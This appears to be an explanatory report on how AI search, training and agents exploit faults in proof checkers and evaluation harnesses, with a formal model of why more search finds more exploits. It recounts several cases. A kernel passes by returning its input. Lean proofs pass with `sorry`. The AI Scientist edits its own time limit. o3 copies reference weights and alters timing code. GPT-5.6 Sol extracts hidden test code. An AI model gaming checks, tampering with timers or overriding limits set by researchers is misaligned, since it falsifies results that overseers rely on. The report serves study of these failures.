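# When AI search exploits its own checker: proof checkers and evaluation harnesses

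## Search, checkers and the ways a checker can fail

A checker exploit is a program or proof that an automatic checker accepts, or scores highly, because of a fault in the checking, not because it does the task. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model's task was to write a fast graphics-processor version of ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its program tested whether the input had the same shape as the benchmark's input and, if so, returned it unchanged. The benchmark's inputs contained no negative numbers, so the answers were right, and the reported speedup was 374-fold.

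Checker exploits are a kind of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving the intended goal. They are a practical concern wherever nobody reads the output. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) report in *AXLE* that one company's service for checking and editing proofs received more than 500 million requests, and people can have looked at only a small fraction of them.

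### The loop and its common forms

The systems in this report all run the same loop. A model proposes candidates, a checker accepts, rejects or scores each one, and a selection rule keeps the best. The evaluation harness is the code around the checker that runs the candidates, times them, reads the result and reports a score. A search process is any procedure that repeats this loop many times, keeping or reinforcing whatever scored best.

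The simplest form of search is repeated sampling, which draws N candidates independently and keeps any that pass the checker. The usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems for which the checker accepts at least one of N attempts. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated sampling on tasks that chain several operations of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. With one attempt per task, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote a correct program faster than PyTorch's own on 4% of the tasks; with 100 attempts, it did so on 37%. But on 34 variants of another operation, convolution, 100 attempts produced no correct program.

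Evolutionary search gives the model the best candidates found so far and asks for variations, so a program that scores high for a bad reason becomes a parent of the next generation. Tree search builds a solution one step at a time and explores the promising branches further. The theorem prover in *Aristotle* (2025) uses tree search. Once it finds a proof, the system writes it out as a complete file and checks the whole file again.

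Reinforcement learning differs from the other forms because it changes the model. Xin and colleagues describe a typical training step as sampling thousands of candidate proofs, checking each one and using the results as rewards. If the checker accepted incomplete proofs, training would teach the model to write them, and deleting those proofs afterwards would not reverse the change to the model.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for score, and it grows with the number of candidates or training steps. Checking alone can take a lot of hardware. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) cites 640 processor cores for one prover's reinforcement learning and thousands for another's tree search.

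### From a GPU kernel to a speedup

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Each of KernelBench's 250 tasks contains a piece of ordinary PyTorch code, the reference, and the shapes of its inputs. The harness generates random inputs of those shapes and runs both the reference and the candidate on them. It then compares the two outputs number by number, with some allowance for rounding. The candidate has to agree with the reference on five random inputs.

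Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five inputs are enough. Of 100 generated GPU kernels, 50 matched the reference on all five inputs and on all hundred inputs of a longer run, while the 19 that produced wrong values failed every time in both. This is decent evidence that five inputs catch accidental bugs. But even a hundred inputs would not have caught the ReLU program, because more draws from the same distribution would still contain no negative numbers.

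Timing comes next. The harness runs the candidate three times to warm up the hardware and then 100 times for the record, with a timer that places one marker in the processor's queue of work before each run and another after it. It times the reference too, averages each set, and divides:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}}$$

If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2. The main score, $\text{fast}_p$, is the fraction of tasks on which the candidate is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the reference.

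The trusted base of a result is all the code that must be correct for an acceptance to be valid. Here it is large, including the input generator, the comparison, the timer, the reference implementation, PyTorch and the processor's driver. Worse, the harness compiles the candidate into a PyTorch extension and runs it like any other operation, so the code under test shares memory and a clock with the code that tests it.

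The speedup is also a ratio, so it rises when the reference is slow as well as when the candidate is fast. Zhang and colleagues found that KernelBench ran its references with a standard acceleration for matrix multiplication switched off. Turning it on and using harder tests cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than plain PyTorch. The slow reference alone affected 21.2% of the problems and the weak tests alone affected 11.6%, so much of the lost speedup had little to do with test-specific shortcuts.

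### From a Lean proof to a pass

Lean is the proof assistant in which most current AI provers write machine-checkable proofs. A candidate goes through six stages, the first four of which follow the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*:

1. The source text holds a theorem statement and a proof.
2. Lean translates the text into a small core language. During this translation it runs the proof's tactics, commands that each build part of the proof automatically.
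3. The proof kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every logical step of the finished proof and whether it establishes the theorem as written. If so, Lean adds the theorem to its table of known facts, the environment.
4. Lean writes messages to a log, each with a severity: information, warning or error.
5. A harness program reads the messages. Many harnesses use the tool in Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, which returns the messages and a list of the proof's unfinished places in a machine-readable format. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) uses a server that wraps such a tool in order to check many proofs in parallel.
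6. If the messages satisfy the harness's rule, it reports a pass.

Tactics are outside the trusted base. They can be complicated or buggy because the proof kernel checks whatever they produce. This makes Lean attractive for AI, since no one has to trust the model either. But the trusted base includes more than the proof kernel. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, someone who exports a proof and checks it with a separate program needs to trust Lean's logic, that program and the machine. Someone who doesn't export it also has to trust the parser and the translation into the core language. If a harness judges proofs by Lean's messages, its users also have to trust the log and the way the harness reads it.

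The standard example is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The line `theorem t : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry` compiles with a warning but no error, so a harness that checks only for errors would accept this false theorem as proved. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished theorems from real projects, gives this as the reason a successful build is not enough. One remedy is to search the text of the file. *MathlibLemma* (2026) strips out the comments and then rejects any file containing `sorry`, its synonyms, or declarations that could introduce new assumptions.

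An axiom check is more thorough. It lists the unproved assumptions on which a theorem depends, including those it inherits from other theorems, and a sound proof should show at most Lean's three standard axioms. A `sorry` anywhere underneath appears as an extra axiom. So does the tactic `native_decide`, which settles a statement by running compiled code and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* arranges the available checks as a ladder, on which each rung also keeps the protection of the rungs above it in this table:

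| Check | What it newly catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No error messages | Failed proof steps | `sorry`, new axioms, an altered theorem statement |
| Axiom check | `sorry` and new axioms, including inherited ones | An altered statement; theorems that bypassed the proof kernel |
| lean4checker, which replays stored proofs | Theorems that bypassed the proof kernel | An altered statement; forged build files |
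| Comparator, which works from a trusted copy of the statement | An altered statement; code that attacks the checking machine | A wrong statement in the trusted copy; a bug common to every proof kernel in use |

The stricter checks take longer. On 1,000 real requests, Xin and colleagues found that Comparator was 99 times slower at the median than their own tool, which looks for `sorry`, extra axioms and altered statements but does not replay the proofs. In a training run with thousands of proofs per step, that difference is a strong reason to use a less strict check.

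### Four places for the fault

The core checker may be wrong. The ReLU program is an example, since ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, and a comparison on those inputs alone can't distinguish it from a program that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues repaired the comparison by also multiplying the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the change of sign caught most of the failures. Checkers for programs will always have some weakness of this sort, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function. Checking a finished proof is easier, and the proof kernel would accept a wrong proof only if the kernel had a bug or Lean's logic had a flaw.

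A harness can also misread the output of a working checker. The "no errors" rule accepts a proof containing `sorry` because Lean reports `sorry` as a warning, not an error. In the `apply?` bug that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 ran into, even the warning was missing. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists GPU programs that do no work but pass because the harness reads their answer from memory that still holds the reference's output. Others run their work in one queue while the harness times another.

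Tampering is a checker exploit in which the candidate alters the checking code, its settings or its clock. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found timer manipulation in live GPU kernel competitions whose evaluation code was public. Tampering is also possible in Lean, because a proof file can contain code that performs arbitrary actions when Lean runs it, so the procedure in Reservoir's *Comparator* builds the candidate inside a sandbox. The line between tampering and misreading is a bit blurry, because a program can move its work to another queue, where it isn't timed, without altering the timer.

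Finally, the task itself may be misstated, and then there is no checker exploit, however absurd the accepted answer looks. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The original, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite word $W$ in the letters a and b that repeats with smallest period $N$, where $N > 2^n$ for a positive integer $n$. The solver has to show that at least $n$ finite words can each take either letter at either end and still occur in $W$. To express "smallest", the Lean version assumed that no smaller number is a period:

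$$\forall N' < N,\ \neg\,\text{Periodic}(W, N')$$

But $N'$ can be 0, and every word has period 0, since shifting it by zero places changes nothing. Because $N$ is at least 3, the assumption covers the case $N' = 0$, where it is false. Anything follows from a contradiction, and a model used this one to prove the theorem in a few lines, without using the combinatorics.

The proof kernel was right to accept this proof, because the theorem as written is true. Comparator should also accept it, because the candidate proves exactly the statement in the task. The correction is to add $0 < N' < N$ to the problem, and the checker needs no change. CombiBench has since fixed the problem.

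Misstated tasks are common enough to make any count of exploits less reliable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were mechanically certified as defects, for instance by a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. The versions overlap, so the 398 can include the same defect several times. Of the 398, 199 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, where a problem file asserts a fact that a prover could then cite.

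Defects in the problems can also lower provers' scores. Two provers had solved none of 20 certified problems, but after the same researchers corrected them, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The original versions had been impossible. AI review does not reliably catch misstatements. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, three misstated goals passed several rounds of AI self-review before a person constructed counterexamples.

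People who build Lean tools disagree about whether AI provers exploit faults in the checking itself as often as arguments from optimization pressure would suggest. By those arguments, a search that tries more candidates, or trains longer against the same checker, should find more of the checker's errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to "find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside deliberate attacks. Xin and colleagues, however, knowingly left a loophole open to gain speed, on the grounds that typical AI-generated proofs rarely use it.

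## Why more search is expected to find more checker errors

The argument starts with Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023). For a checker, the regularity is that programs that pass the tests are usually correct. This can hold for programs that people wrote in good faith but fail for programs that a search kept only because they passed.

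Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four versions of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The regressional and extremal versions matter most here. In the regressional version, a high score reflects both merit and error, so selecting for high scores also selects for error. In the extremal version, score and merit are correlated over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, as with the 374-fold ReLU speedup.

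In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the idea to AI. They imagined an agent that discovers a buffer overflow, a kind of memory bug, in the code that computes its reward. They pointed out that the agent would treat using the bug as a strategy like any other. They argued that a workable exploit becomes more likely as the agent and its range of strategies grow more complex, just as bugs become more likely in more complex programs.

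Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1$ be the true value of a way of behaving and $J_2$ its score. The score is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two measures rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning the attic, the score is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the score is incomplete but not hackable.

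Their main theorem is stricter than that example suggests. If a system can choose any behavior, including random mixtures, a score that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors exactly as the true goal does. A pass/fail checker fails this condition if it wrongly accepts even one program. A system that always submits that program scores 1 without ever doing the task, while a system that submits a correct program half the time and a failing one otherwise scores 0.5.

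By this standard, nearly every real checker is hackable, which limits what the definition can predict. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether a search finds an exploit depends on how often it proposes one.

### Programs that beat their tests before language models

Evolutionary programs had been finding exploits for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, including several about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs. GenProg mutates a program's code, runs a suite of tests on each variant and produces more offspring from the variants that pass more tests.

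Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the harness compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files. The harness gave full marks when a file was missing, so the other variants, which were still visibly broken, also got perfect scores. A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

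An exploit can also produce a score that no real solution could reach. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and programs scored better if they put less force on the aircraft. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

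Lehman and colleagues conclude that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing the task. The anecdotes are good evidence that this happens, but they don't reliably indicate how often. The organizers asked for surprising results and chose from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened.

### A model of repeated sampling

Suppose a model attempts one problem $N$ times. Each attempt is an honest solution with probability $p$, an exploit with probability $q$, and otherwise a failure that the checker rejects. "Honest" here only means that the attempt does the task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of them is an exploit is $(1-q)^N$, so

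$$P(\text{at least one exploit}) = 1-(1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is 0.0001, or one attempt in 10,000, the chance of at least one exploit is about 1% with 100 attempts and about 56% with 8,192. Budgets of this size are realistic, since *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports results from 10,000 samples per problem.

The share of exploits among accepted attempts behaves differently. On average there are $Np$ honest solutions and $Nq$ exploits, and $N$ cancels:

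$$\text{exploit share} = \frac{Nq}{Np+Nq} = \frac{q}{p+q}$$

If $p$ is 0.1, then 8,192 attempts produce about 819 honest solutions and 0.8 exploits, so about 0.1% of accepted answers are exploits. If $p$ is 0.0001, the same as the exploit rate, half are exploits. If $p$ is zero, they all are. More sampling therefore makes it likelier that at least one accepted answer is an exploit, but it doesn't raise the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer to a given problem is one.

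Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact version for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. In the notation used here, it is

$$P(\text{correct answer submitted}) = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction in front of it doesn't change, so more attempts can't raise the chance of success above $p/(p+q)$.

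Results change again when a search works through many problems of different difficulty. Take 100 problems with $q = 0.0001$ throughout. On 90 of them $p$ is 0.1, and on the other ten it is zero. The search keeps one accepted answer per problem, and the expected results are:

| Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Exploits among them | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
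| 100 | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 8,192 | 95.6 | 5.7 | 5.9% |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 10.1 | 10.1% |

By 100 attempts, the search has solved essentially all of the solvable problems, so every later gain in pass@N comes from exploits. On a benchmark, the rise from 90 to 95.6 would look like progress.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with rather thin tests. Among programs that passed the tests, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out early and left the hard ones. They built a model of the process with two levels of task difficulty. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, it implies that 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. The figure rises to 42% for tasks that need a second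 attempt and 58% for those that need a third.

### When the search keeps the highest score

A pass/fail checker treats an exploit and an honest solution alike, but a search for the fastest program ranks the programs that pass, and an exploit can get a score that no honest program can match. In the earlier problem with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.0001$, a system that picks an accepted answer at random picks an exploit 0.1% of the time. If every exploit outscores every honest solution, a system that keeps the highest-scoring answer ends with an exploit whenever it has found one, which happens 56% of the time with 8,192 attempts.

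Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works this out formally. The paper compares three ways of optimizing against an imperfect score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. The clearest sign of trouble in each is a step that raises the average score while lowering the average true value. Wahi illustrates this with a model that has only five possible outputs:

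| Output | Chance per draw | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scores are roughly right for the common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. If the search draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it returns e with probability $1-0.995^n$. The average true value is 0.31 with one draw and peaks at 0.68 with eight, when the search usually returns c or d. It then falls to 0.29 with 100 draws and approaches 0.10 as e becomes nearly certain to be returned. The average score keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only the score couldn't tell when to stop.

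The decline can start with little search. In a second version, the scorer overrates the common and worthless output a, and the true value falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with the second draw.

Limiting how far selection can move a model from its ordinary behavior also limits the damage, but the resulting bound is not much use for large searches. Wahi measures that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Keeping the best of $n$ draws produces a divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If the scorer's errors span a range of width $M$, a divergence of $d$ can change the average error by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. The average error can't change by more than $M$ anyway, and from 20 draws onwards the bound based on $n$ alone is larger than $M$.

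How far a method shifts the output probabilities is also a poor guide to how exposed it is to the checker's errors. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs that start out equally likely, where the scorer overrates only the second. One method shifts most of the probability to the first output, and another shifts a little to the second. By the same measure, the first method moves more than 20 times as far, yet it produces the overrated output less often. Optimization pressure leads to exploits only where it pushes towards the checker's errors.

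These are exact calculations on invented distributions, and Wahi ran no new experiments on language models. The framework also assumes a fixed environment, so it doesn't fully cover tampering.

Keeping only the highest-scoring attempt can also help, because it filters out exploits that score worse than good honest solutions. Iyengar proves that, as attempts increase, the chance of ending on a correct answer approaches the share of correct answers in the top score band. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward, which would at least reduce an absurd score to a tie with the best honest ones. But they add that a cap wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

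### When training carries an exploit to other problems

In repeated sampling, $q$ stays fixed because the model never learns from the result. Reinforcement learning removes that limit. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a common training method behaves like natural selection among types of answer. In its basic form, if $x_i$ is the share of attempts of type $i$, $f_i$ is the average reward for that type and $\bar f$ is the average over all attempts, then

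$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Types of answers that score above average become more common, and the others become rarer. Rad and colleagues assume that the checker's errors are random. Wrong answers then disappear as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and the errors only slow the process down.

An exploit is a systematic error rather than a random one, because the checker accepts it every time. It gets the same reward as an honest solution, so training doesn't favor the honest one. On a problem where $p$ is zero, only the exploit gets any reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, but can't learn to trigger a random one.

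In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) planted errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker systematically accepted certain wrong answers, some runs got stuck at a mediocre level and others collapsed. The outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than the overall error rate, so the danger is hard to judge in advance from an audit that reports only the rate.

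All problems share one set of weights, so a reward on one problem changes the model's behavior on the rest. Suppose each training step makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. With $q = 0.0001$, the chance that at least one exploit earns a reward is 55% in the first step and above 99.9% within ten. If each step then raised $q$ by 10%, a rate chosen only for illustration, $q$ would reach 0.01 after 49 steps. On problems where $p$ is still 0.1, the exploit share would have risen from 0.1% to 9%. This can happen with an exploit of the harness itself, which can earn rewards on every problem, but not with one tied to a single faulty test.

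A saved prompt can also carry an exploit forward, as offspring do in evolutionary search. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised an AI judge's pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by using words the judge favored, although the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Where the model could go wrong

Success rates vary between problems, so treating repeated attempts at a problem as independent draws from one average rate overestimates the chance that at least one succeeds. Iyengar gives an example with honest solutions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate per attempt is 27% on MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

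Exploits probably cluster even more. Suppose that $q$ averages 0.0001 because it is 0.01 on one problem in 100 and zero on the others. Then 8,192 attempts find an exploit on about 1% of problems instead of 56%, and further search adds almost nothing. Errors in real test suites do seem to cluster. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the coding tasks examined accepted a wrong patch. The tests for the other tasks were presumably harder to exploit.

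The model may also never propose an answer that triggers the error. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, a type that starts at zero stays at zero, so training can amplify an exploit but can't create one. Wahi objects that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. This is true but makes little practical difference. If $q$ is one in a trillion, 8,192 attempts have less than one chance in 100 million of finding the exploit. Stroebl and colleagues go further and class proof checkers as "oracles" that never accept a wrong answer. This assumption is fair for a bug-free proof kernel, but not for the harness around it.

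In program repair, exploits were easier to find than honest solutions. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair systems on 69 real defects in eight open-source programs. For 45 of the defects, the systems' search spaces contained no correct patch. For the others, wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones in the explored spaces by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP, whose test suite was about ten times larger than any other in the study, the ratio was only in the tens. Enlarging the search space often led the systems to repair fewer defects, partly because a wrong patch passed the tests before the search reached the correct one.

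Those systems, however, built patches from fixed templates, and a language model trained on human code should propose correct patches much more often. Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models' passing programs were wrong less often. If $p$ grows faster than $q$ as models improve, exploits could become rarer even as searches get larger. But a stronger model may also be better at finding exploits, and the mathematics doesn't determine which effect is larger.

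### Predictions

The argument makes five predictions that real cases could contradict:

1. With a fixed model and a pass/fail checker, exploits should appear mainly on problems that the model can't solve honestly. The number of exploits per attempt should stay level as $N$ grows, and a rise would mean that something is carrying them forward.
2. In searches that keep the highest score, an exploit should often be the winning entry, and by an implausible margin. Large searches whose top results hold up under inspection would count against this.
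3. In reinforcement learning, an exploit should go from rare to common within a single run and turn up on unrelated problems.
4. Repairing one error should lower $q$ without bringing it to zero, so the same search should later find another. Lehman and colleagues tell of physicists who used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.
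5. Exploits should come mostly from the large and complicated parts of the trusted base, such as timers, input generators and the code that reads Lean's messages. If searches broke the proof kernel about as often as they broke harnesses, complexity would be a poor guide to where the errors are.

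## Agents that changed their own time limits and timers

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a system of the same name that carries out small machine-learning research projects with almost no human help. Researchers give it a working program, and it proposes an idea, changes the program to test the idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper about the results. The developers, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, found that it could produce hundreds of papers in a week at less than $15 each. They also found that it sometimes responded to a time limit by trying to change the limit.

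### What the AI Scientist did

A language model wrote the code through Aider, an open-source coding assistant. Aider could change any part of the experiment file, which trained a small model and recorded the results. The rest of the system ran the file under a time limit. If the file crashed or ran out of time, the system passed the error back to Aider, which could fix the code and try again up to four times.

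When an experiment took too long, Aider sometimes edited the code to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster or the experiment smaller. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes whose authors include two of the AI Scientist's developers, shows one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four. Neither account reports an experiment that actually gained time this way.

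In a related incident, Aider added a line to the experiment file that launched the same file again. Each copy started another, and the number of running processes grew out of control until a person had to intervene. The developers later described this to Dharna and colleagues as another attempt to run code for longer. That seems doubtful, since a script that endlessly relaunches itself never finishes, and an ordinary bug would explain it just as well. Another run, which nobody has described as a trick, used nearly a terabyte of storage because the code saved a copy of the model after every training step.

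Lu and colleagues report only one relaunch and an unstated number of edited time limits, and they give no rate. For two of their three research areas, they list 412 ideas, of which 209 got through the experiments, so even a dozen edits would have been a small share of the runs. They also don't say how many runs hit the time limit, which matters more than the total number of runs.

The optimization pressure was also low. Nobody trained the model against the time limit, and each experiment had only a handful of retries. The exploit was easy to find without a long search because the error message directly indicated the limit, which was an obvious thing to change.

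### Exploit or debugging?

Neither account mentions an instruction that the limit was fixed, so there are two reasonable ways to read the edits.

Lu and colleagues describe these edits as "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints". On this reading, the limit was the researchers' to set, and being able to edit a file didn't entitle the agent to overrule them. The edits also matter scientifically, because if a new method trains for four hours and a competing method trains for two, the extra time may explain any improvement.

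But the edits also look like debugging. The system reported the time-out as an error and asked Aider to fix the code. Programmers whose jobs stop at a time limit often raise it, and often they are right to, because the limit was a rough guess. The developers were pleased with some of the other changes The AI Scientist made without being asked. For example, they had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their starting programs, and The AI Scientist fixed this in every run that produced a paper from that program. For the agent, a missing folder and a two-hour limit are both obstacles to finishing the experiment. The developers wanted the time limit to stay, but the code alone wouldn't have made that clear.

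A clever scheme is also less likely because the system programs poorly. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), five of the system's 12 ideas failed because of coding errors, and it often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. One experiment was supposed to compare the settings 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the system used 2 every time.

Agents can extend a deadline by accident. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs in which agents did research under a time limit they helped track. In three runs, after software automatically condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. One agent noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension. A monitor that treated every changed deadline as tampering would have flagged all three runs.

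Auditors deal with this ambiguity by setting rules for what counts as an exploit attempt. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts one only if the agent's commands show its purpose, for example by editing the program that collects the results. It doesn't require the agent to state its reasons, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. The auditors left out 11 borderline cases, such as an agent running its own development measurements through an edited copy of a checker. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with the harness as a warning sign, but notes that some changes to which tests run are legitimate compatibility fixes.

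The AI Scientist's edits would be hard to classify under either rule. Changing the limit from two hours to four shows that the agent was trying to get more time, but not that it had any reason to think the change was forbidden. The edits are better evidence of what happens when an agent can change its own constraints than of deliberate cheating.

### METR's measurements of o3

The intent is harder to doubt in the cases collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. In its June 2025 study, "Recent frontier models are reward hacking", METR found reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3 in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks, it found reward hacking in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench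 but little or none of it on HCAST.

One RE-Bench task asks the model to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning that it trains an existing model further on new data. The score depends only on the running time, and lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \log(\text{running time in seconds})$$

A solution is valid only if the faster script produces nearly the same model as the original. The harness therefore adds up the differences between the new model's weights, $w_i$, and those of a reference model, $w_i^{\text{ref}}$, and requires that

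$$\sum_i \left|w_i - w_i^{\text{ref}}\right| < 5.3$$

Copying the reference weights satisfies this condition, since every difference is zero, and takes far less time than training. METR saw o3 cheat in nearly every run of this task. In another task, METR asked o3 to make a program faster, and o3 altered the timing software so that it always showed a fast result.

Copying a model involves no training, and altering a timer doesn't make a program faster, so neither trick can be mistaken for debugging. When METR asked the models whether such strategies matched what the user wanted, the models disavowed them. They could therefore recognize the problem afterwards, but this doesn't prove that they had considered it during the task.

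METR tried several changes to the instructions, including one that presented the work as part of the fight against Alzheimer's disease, but none helped much.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published an independent reproduction of the fine-tuning task on its blog. A course participant ran o3 ten times on a version of the task adapted to different testing software. Another language model marked all ten submissions as cheating, which agrees with METR's result. In some of its visible messages, o3 wrote that scoring didn't require real training.

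Clearer instructions again failed to stop the cheating. The participant added a sentence telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but o3 kept cheating as before. A longer rewrite of the whole prompt, with an explicit ban on copying, made no difference, and neither did rephrasing the task as a casual request from a colleague about to go to lunch.

In one new result, the judge marked only three of ten runs as cheating when the prompt warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification. In the other seven, o3 tried plausible ways to make the training faster. The gap between ten and three is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few runs, but BlueDot's participant had tested the judge on only a few examples.

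o3 made seven honest attempts, so it had other approaches available when it cheated. This fits the earlier prediction for tasks that reward the highest score, because no real training run can be as fast as copying a file.

### What evaluators have found in newer models

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, cites METR's later count for OpenAI's GPT-5, which cheated in 18 of 789 runs on RE-Bench and HCAST together, or 2.3%. Pooling o3's results in the same way gives 3.9%. GPT-5's lower rate may not reflect an improvement, because the pooled figure depends heavily on how many of the runs come from RE-Bench, where o3 cheated about 40 times as often as on HCAST.

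A year later, the problem was large enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, but did not give the rate. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

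METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with the runs that involved cheating:

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
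| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle row is so uncertain because the model tried to cheat in every run on several of the long tasks, so discarding those runs left no data for those tasks. This is roughly what we would expect from the optimization-pressure argument for problems that a model can't solve honestly, although METR can't tell whether the model would have solved them if it hadn't cheated.

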